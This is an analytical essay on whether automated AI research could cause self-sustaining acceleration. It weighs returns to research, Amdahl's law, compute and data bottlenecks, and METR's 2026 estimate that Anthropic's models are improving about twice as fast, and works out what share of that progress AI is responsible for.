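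The estimates differ partly because they assume different levels of automation. Cunningham and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, put the return to research (r) near one, but they multiply it by the contribution AI systems make now. Eth and Davidson multiply it by the contribution AI systems would make if they did all the research. As AI systems take over more of the research, the gain should rise from its current level towards r. It could therefore pass one half well before full automation, but whether it would ever pass one depends on r, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

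### Better researchers or more of them

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

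Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it can do per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their tasks with less compute, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns to both capability and efficiency to be above one.

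To estimate the return for efficiency, Tadepalli compares the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance (about 2.5-fold) with the growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a return of 3.45.

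Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out experimental compute. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency really improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

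The high figure for capability depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. That is reasonable for programming, but less so for choosing what to work on. An experienced scientist might take an hour to recognise that a line of research is a dead end, and a model that can complete a week-long coding task could still get it wrong. If much of the remaining human work is like this, models with longer time horizons would automate less of it than Tadepalli calculates, and capability could be the limit after all.

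### How acceleration could stay narrow

Even a gain above one might not speed up progress in everything AI systems can do. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. They contrast these with broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. A model could keep getting better at making training code run faster without improving nearly as much at managing a project or advising a patient.

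Narrow acceleration is most likely in work that a program can check, such as software development, games and much of mathematics. In work that is harder to check, feedback is slower or depends on someone's opinion, so extra AI researchers help less.

How far the acceleration spreads depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to a model's broad abilities. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three. If every doubling improves a model's coding by the same amount, its coding improves faster and faster. If each doubling improves its judgment by only half as much as the previous one did, its judgment improves at a constant pace. Economists measuring AI's value to most businesses might then see little sign of the acceleration.

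Narrow feedback may also produce only a temporary spurt of growth, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, AI may speed up only part of the work. If training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, a tenfold cut to one part lowers the total from 100 to 55. A second tenfold cut to the same part lowers it only to 50.5. Second, some methods have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

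A METR test suggests that spending more on current AI agents is a poor substitute for having better ones. The test used NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Improvements by people cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. An AI agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This is limited evidence about research in general, because it comes from a single run on one heavily optimised program.

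Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. An agent that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in medicine or management as much as in programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but expect self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities to come first. In that period, AI research could be the main driver of progress in coding and algorithms, while improvement in most other abilities still depended mainly on new data and more computing power.

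## What can hold the feedback back

Strong feedback will weaken if AI research runs short of something that AI systems can't supply. Premise 4 is that this doesn't happen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Possible limits came up in 16 of the interviews, including compute in 11 and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

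These counts show which limits the researchers were thinking about, but they don't measure how severe each one is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, and they spoke before AI agents took over most of the coding at Anthropic.

### Human work and Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

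overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days, a speed-up of only 10 times.

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the company's code. If a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, writing it ten times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.8, and review then takes up more than 70% of that time. A company can speed up review by letting AI do more of it, but it then gives up a safeguard.

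Setting the direction of research is probably harder to hand over to AI. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought the main difficulty was validation, because AI systems can produce many ideas but somebody has to pick out the few good ones. A doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick them out, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the most valuable ideas are exceptional. A researcher at a leading company was more hopeful, and argued that human time will stop being a constraint once models can judge their own answers well enough.

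Anthropic answers that setting direction is less than 10% of the work, and that most progress comes from incremental work, which Claude does best. The company argues that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because people could spend most of their time setting direction.

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. Suppose setting the direction of research is 5% of the work and people keep doing it. If AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 6.9 times. At 100 times as fast it is 16.8, and at 1,000 times it is 19.6. Research that went almost 20 times as fast would change the field completely, but later improvements in AI would speed it up very little.

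The gains can keep compounding only if the human share shrinks. In Tadepalli's model it does, because more capable AI takes over more of the tasks. Halving the human share doubles the ceiling, so going from 5% to 2.5% raises it from 20 to 40. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation for a while, as long as AI takes over the remaining work fast enough.

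It is uncertain whether models will improve at judgement as they have at coding. Anthropic suggests that they may acquire it in time, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The company's test of next steps in research sessions gives this modest support, since newer models did better than older ones. But models still usually did worse than the researcher when the researcher had chosen well.

Some evidence also contradicts the claim that most progress is incremental. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines which inventions made pretraining more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Of the gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, 72% came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, with the Transformer. Anthropic itself lists the Transformer among the rare breakthroughs.

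That figure leaves out everything after pretraining, and the Transformer would have achieved much less without years of small engineering improvements that let companies train larger ones. Incremental work can produce a lot of progress between big ideas. But if AI does that work 20 times as fast, it may exhaust the improvements a given design allows 20 times as fast, and further progress would then depend on the next big idea.

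### Growth spurts

Amdahl's law applies to algorithms as well as people, which is why the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues describe come to an end. In the earlier example of a training process with two equal parts, only one of which AI can improve, halving that part at first saves 25% of the total. Once that part has been cut tenfold, halving it again saves less than 5% of the remaining total.

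This lowers the loop gain. If the rest of the loop stayed the same, a gain that started at 1.2 would have fallen to about 0.2 by then. The part that AI cannot improve now limits progress, which slows until a person or a better model finds a way to improve that part too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with network design, where checking takes many more. But network design may be the work that matters most if the Transformer, itself a network design, produced most of the past gains in pretraining.

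### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even AI systems with excellent judgement would need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on whether research labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas in advance. If they are complements, adding one helps little without more of the other, so a laboratory that doubled its researchers but kept the same chips might find that they only wait longer to run their experiments.

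When labour and compute are complements, there is a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to calculate that, in one case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers working with today's compute would speed up progress in AI software only about 30 times. The table gives the ceiling for other degrees of substitutability, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight.

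| Substitutability of labour and compute | Largest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 (Davidson's case) | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

A value slightly below one would therefore hardly matter, while a value of 0.5 would stop the feedback almost at once. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this value from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A company that can replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same.

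Whether research labor can easily replace compute depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu used raw computing power, they estimated a substitutability of 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. They then measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run. Frontier models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though chips have become cheaper. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

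Neither figure is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources. No company had published how much compute it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. The second estimate is meant to measure the effect of changes in that number, so it could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge.

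The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

History gives some reason to doubt that compute and researchers are strong complements. Compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade without research stalling for lack of people. The argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close to frontier size, since those have become more expensive as models have grown.

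Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. With better algorithms, a test model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance, so a company can run more small experiments. But it can't run more experiments at the size of its largest model, because each of those still takes the same number of chips. AI systems doing research could get around this limit if they were better than people at predicting from small models what will work in large ones. If a reliable test needed a thousandth of the compute of a full run, instead of a hundredth, the same chips could test ten times as many ideas.

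In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Their own estimates of the return to research are among those that make an explosion look possible, so they aren't arguing as sceptics.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of people would make it cheaper. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements. Managers may misjudge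 this, but their answers would be better evidence than a ratio assumed from one news report.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Compute could also hold back the feedback by limiting the gains from better algorithms. To measure these gains, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and checked how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

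An earlier estimate put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test. Most of the difference seems to come from algorithms that help large models more than small ones. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Even an early Transformer has an advantage of about 350-fold when the trend is extrapolated to the compute of 2023.

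Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody is inventing anything. If a company trained the same Transformer design with more compute every year, its models would look more and more efficient compared with LSTMs. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

Some of the progress that economists have credited to research may therefore be due to growing compute, which would make the return to research lower than it looks. Forethought, a research group that generally takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, concedes this in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the estimated return would also halve, and Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become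 0.6 to 0.95. Fully automated research could then still be the main driver of progress, but it couldn't sustain an acceleration without more chips.

The finding depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend become large at the scale of 2023 models. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since then.

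Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models but explain it differently. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well. An AI system told to improve itself with a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, though the slow progress at small scale counts somewhat against it, since university groups have had good reason to look for such algorithms for years. But they have had far less research labour than a company with thousands of AI agents.

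If the feedback does need more compute, it will depend on things outside the laboratory, such as chip factories, power grids, investors and local support for data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Laboratories also use their chips to serve customers, and researchers in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues pointed out that this compute isn't available for research.

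### Running out of data

Some researchers think that even the progress usually credited to algorithms comes mostly from better data. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers it a real possibility. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining public training recipes from different years with public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

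Most of the datasets were better selections from the same collection of web pages. This could limit the feedback, because developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed collection. Patel and Han don't claim that pretraining has reached that limit, and they didn't test whether AI-generated text can replace text from the web.

Their models were also very small. Small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. AI could also speed up data selection, since an agent can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best.

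Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, because a model learns from its own attempts. Millidge notes that it also relied on a breakthrough in data. It began to work well only once pretrained models could succeed at some of the tasks, since a model that always fails has nothing to learn from.

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Quantity is the least worrying for research, because a laboratory can use the same data in every experiment. Quality is a bigger problem. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and they also build practice tasks from human-written software. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of compute.

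A lack of training data becomes a problem when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models work well with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, tutorials and programs that deal with it, not just the original paper. Nothing similar will exist for a design that an AI system invented last week. A model might therefore match human researchers on the methods it learned from people but fall behind them on those it invents, until it generates enough examples or can learn from fewer.

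Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency would take 8, 6 and 4.5 months with unlimited good data. If poor data makes each one take 50% longer, they would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each still shorter than the last.

The acceleration continues only if the handicap stays about the same. If the handicap were zero for the first doubling, 50% for the second and 125% for the third, the doublings would take 8, 9 and about 10 months, and there would be no acceleration. The handicap could grow like this if examples became harder to check as they went further beyond what people can do. Automatic checks make that less likely in mathematics and programming, but it seems quite possible in the choice of research problems.

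Forethought is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers. AI has plenty of code to learn from but very little data that shows good research judgement. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. This lack of data could be one reason that setting research direction stays with people for longer than coding did.

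### How short a generation can get

The last limit is time, because an improvement made in a laboratory helps to produce the next only after someone has built it into a system and put that system to work. Most economic models treat AI progress as continuous, so that every small improvement helps immediately. To account for this delay, Ord models progress as a series of separate generations, each with its own gain in capability and generation time.

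He uses this to find out when capability would have a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date. His theorem states that this happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that their sum, over infinitely many generations, is finite.
- Capability grows without bound as the generations go on.

A very strong result on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles with every generation. In one laboratory, each generation takes 12 months. In another, the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

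| Generations completed | Capability | Months passed, constant generation time | Months passed, halving generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 23.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 |

Capability grows exponentially but stays finite at every date if each generation takes the same amount of time. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months, so capability passes every finite level before then, even if each generation adds only one unit of capability instead of doubling it.

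Even if the generation time approaches zero, there may be no date by which infinitely many generations have finished. If the nth generation took 12/n months (12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time would still grow without limit. The first 100 generations would take just over five years and the first 10,000 almost ten.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. If capability starts at 2 and each generation squares it, capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four generations. The percentage gain rises every time, but only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Ord concludes that growth rates rising month after month don't show that an asymptote is coming.

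He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing the next type of chip-printing machine takes decades. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements while everything else stayed the same.

Ord sketches how progress might go if generation times have a minimum. Progress speeds up as AI systems take over the work and the generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential and fast, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Eventually progress levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

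That steady phase could still be very fast. If the shortest possible generation took three months and each generation doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year, compared with about threefold in recent years. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up is dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and research never accelerated again, every year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

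## How much of current progress is due to AI, and when that share could pass half

None of these limits seems to have slowed Anthropic yet. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's research in 2026, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI is responsible for most of the increase. No published work tests premise 3 more directly. But the increase is only about half of the current pace, so METR's central figures put AI's share of that pace somewhat below half.

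### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's examination of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

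METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could start using those models. The dates are useful because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before anyone outside hears of it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the models itself.

Including unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its small Haiku models, to about 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the results from the public models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and progress at the old rate otherwise, but the later internal models don't fit that explanation.

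Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful for premise 3, because they bear directly on whether better methods caused the acceleration. They still might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

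Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Outsiders therefore have a judgment from people who saw the data, and one benchmark measurement they can examine in more detail.

### The measured acceleration

That measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady percentage growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

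The interval understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choices behind the analysis, such as which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks on a single scale. The further apart it places the hardest tasks, the more the newest models seem to have improved. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

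When METR included models from all developers, progress accelerated only 1.4-fold. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the lower figure could be the misleading one. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic had previously been improving comparatively slowly, which makes any later rise look larger.

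METR's overall conclusion that progress is about twice as fast also draws on the redacted evidence. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a restriction AP (2026) left out when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Nobody has shown, for example, that the models' judgment about what to research is improving at twice its old rate.

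Anthropic's estimate was similar but slightly lower. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using data from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is set at two. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

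### From the acceleration to AI's share of the pace

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It estimates that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the remaining acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and says it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The only cause METR confidently rules out is faster growth in training compute.

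METR's two central figures imply that AI accounts for 40% of Anthropic's current progress, although METR does not state a share itself. If the old rate was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. AI's share of the current rate is therefore 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Current rate (old rate = 1) | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
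|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% |

AI's share exceeds half only in the bottom row, where progress is three times as fast as before, and only if AI caused well over half of the increase. If the rate doubled, AI would have to cause all of the increase to reach 50%.

The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old rate, which can't be quite right. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, about eight months before the baseline period ended, and by November heavy users at the company thought AI had doubled their output. If AI already accounted for 10% of the old rate, its present share is 45%, and if it accounted for 20%, the share is exactly half. Twenty percent seems too high as an average for March 2024 to October 2025, since AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's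 code for most of the first year. About 5% seems more plausible, and would put the share between 42% and 43%.

It also assumes that the causes add up. If newly hired researchers are productive largely because they have Claude, removing either the hires or Claude would eliminate some of the same progress, so any split of the credit between them is partly arbitrary. METR's 80% figure depends on such a choice, possibly an unintended one.

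Even at 40%, AI may already be the largest single cause of progress, though it isn't the main driver because its share is less than half. Over the past decade, hardware and spending accounted for about 55% of the growth in effective compute. If the same was true of Anthropic's old rate, and its training compute is still growing as fast as before, compute now contributes 0.55 out of 2, or about 27%. The remaining third comes from people's research and whatever else changed.

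A share of 40% also implies a loop gain of about 0.4, or more if the feedback has not yet had its full effect. A gain of 0.4 is between those implied by an uplift of two (less than 0.3) and an uplift of four (a little under 0.6).

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

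Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the whole acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 to bring the total from 1 to 2, which is three times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

If labour and experimental compute have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and only labour speeds up, the pace of algorithmic progress is multiplied by the square root of the labour uplift. Doubling or tripling that pace therefore requires a labour uplift of about four to nine times.

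Ideas get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace also takes a growing uplift. Cotra roughly guesses that, after several months of faster progress, Anthropic now needs a tenfold uplift, meaning that each researcher would do ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing every day.

Anthropic's staff do report something like that. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes how well this matches, but METR gave the polls little weight. The employees who voted had probably not worked out what would have happened without AI.

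The estimate of around two was for the middle of 2026, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since then, but going from two to ten in a few months would still be a large jump. The required uplift is smaller if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. Algorithms would then have improved at 0.7 without AI and at 1.5 with it, or 2.1 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 4.6 before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

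The gap nearly closes if progress has become only 1.4 times as fast. In that case, AI would have raised the contribution from algorithms from 0.58 to 0.9, and an uplift of 2.4 would be enough to explain the increase. The evidence on uplift therefore better fits the lower measurement, which implies an AI share of about 23%. METR's staff saw evidence that might justify the higher figure, but outsiders can't check whether it does. A share between 20% and 45% seems a reasonable summary of the public evidence, though the upper part of that range depends heavily on METR's judgment.

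### Whether reasoning models explain it

AI progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked which best predicted the following six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch warns that the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more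 reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

People made those changes, which raised the rate of progress on these measures around 2024 by at least as much as METR now finds at Anthropic. AI systems contributed very little to research at the time, so an acceleration of that size does not prove that there is feedback.

The timing also affects METR's baseline. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, 11 months into the 19-month baseline period. Suppose the company's models improved at a rate of 1 before that date and 2 afterwards, for an average of about 1.4 over the baseline. If Anthropic then continued at 2 without any help from AI, its progress would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.4. If the later rate were 3 instead of 2, the apparent speedup would be about 1.6.

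These are probably overestimates, because the one-off jump from reasoning models would have raised growth during the baseline and made the later acceleration look smaller. But the effect could be large enough to matter. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and reasoning models account for 0.4 of that increase, AI accounts for at most 0.6, or 30% of the current pace.

METR's belief that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause.

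### What Mythos Preview showed

Claude Mythos Preview set off a similar argument in the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, six months of progress seemed to have happened in two. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* weighed four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, AI finally learning general skills for long tasks, and a real speed-up in research.

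Todd found the first two most plausible. One model is a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the index, so it might just have caught up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can make one jump like that by bringing spending forward, but it can't keep making its models five times larger every few months.

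Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's figures. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that both came from the same Anthropic scores, converted in different ways. The apparent disagreement therefore mainly shows how much the result depends on the conversion.

Todd rejected faster research as the cause because the estimated speedup was too small to explain a model that arrived three times as fast as the trend predicted. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, not four times as they had reported. After allowing for compute, Todd estimated that this made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even the reported fourfold gain would have less than doubled the rate of progress.

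Later models have weakened the case that Mythos Preview was a product of chance or of one big training run. If it had been a lucky model, the next ones should have fallen back towards the old trend line. Instead, METR now finds a lasting change in the trend more plausible, and it has also ruled out faster growth in training compute. Todd's arithmetic still holds for the spring, but AI could have contributed little to Mythos Preview and a great deal to later models, whose developers could use Mythos Preview.

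### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. This matters here only if they now do it more than before, since a constant amount would affect both the old and new rates. Reinforcement learning makes an increase likely, because the tasks that are easiest to score automatically are useful for both training and testing.

Epoch's fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, gives some support to this explanation. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the setting developers now train for, and progress on it had not sped up. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

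Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, according to Todd, so it may exaggerate how fast the models are improving in general. It may also be the better index for premise 3, because coding is most of what AI systems do in the retraining loop. In that case, the acceleration would be real but limited mainly to coding and agent tasks. Tuning the models to the tests is a more serious objection if they have learned the style of the tests and do no better on Anthropic's actual research code. Outsiders can't determine whether this has happened from scores alone.

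### When AI's share could pass half

On METR's central figures, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate of progress and everything else contributes 1.2 times. If everything else stayed at 1.2, AI's share would pass half once total progress exceeded 2.4 times the old rate, which is only a fifth faster than now.

If AI's contribution was close to zero in October 2025 and keeps growing by 0.8 a year, a very rough estimate is that AI would become the main driver of progress at Anthropic in about April 2027. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.32 and everything else 1.08, and the same method gives early 2029. If progress is three times as fast, AI's share passed half some months ago.

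These dates come from drawing a line through two points, one of which is a guess. The crossover would come earlier if the feedback compounds, because AI's contribution would then grow by more each year, and later if Anthropic has already taken most of the benefit from automating code and the next gains depend on research judgment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours an earlier crossover, although Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

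All of these dates are for one company, which has handed over more of its coding to AI than Google has. The share for the whole industry is probably lower and should pass half later.

### Forecasts of automated research

Most forecasters instead ask when AI systems will be able to do the research themselves. Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Anthropic is probably nowhere near that point, since METR found that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. AI could account for more than half of the pace of progress at a time when dismissing the staff would still bring research almost to a halt.

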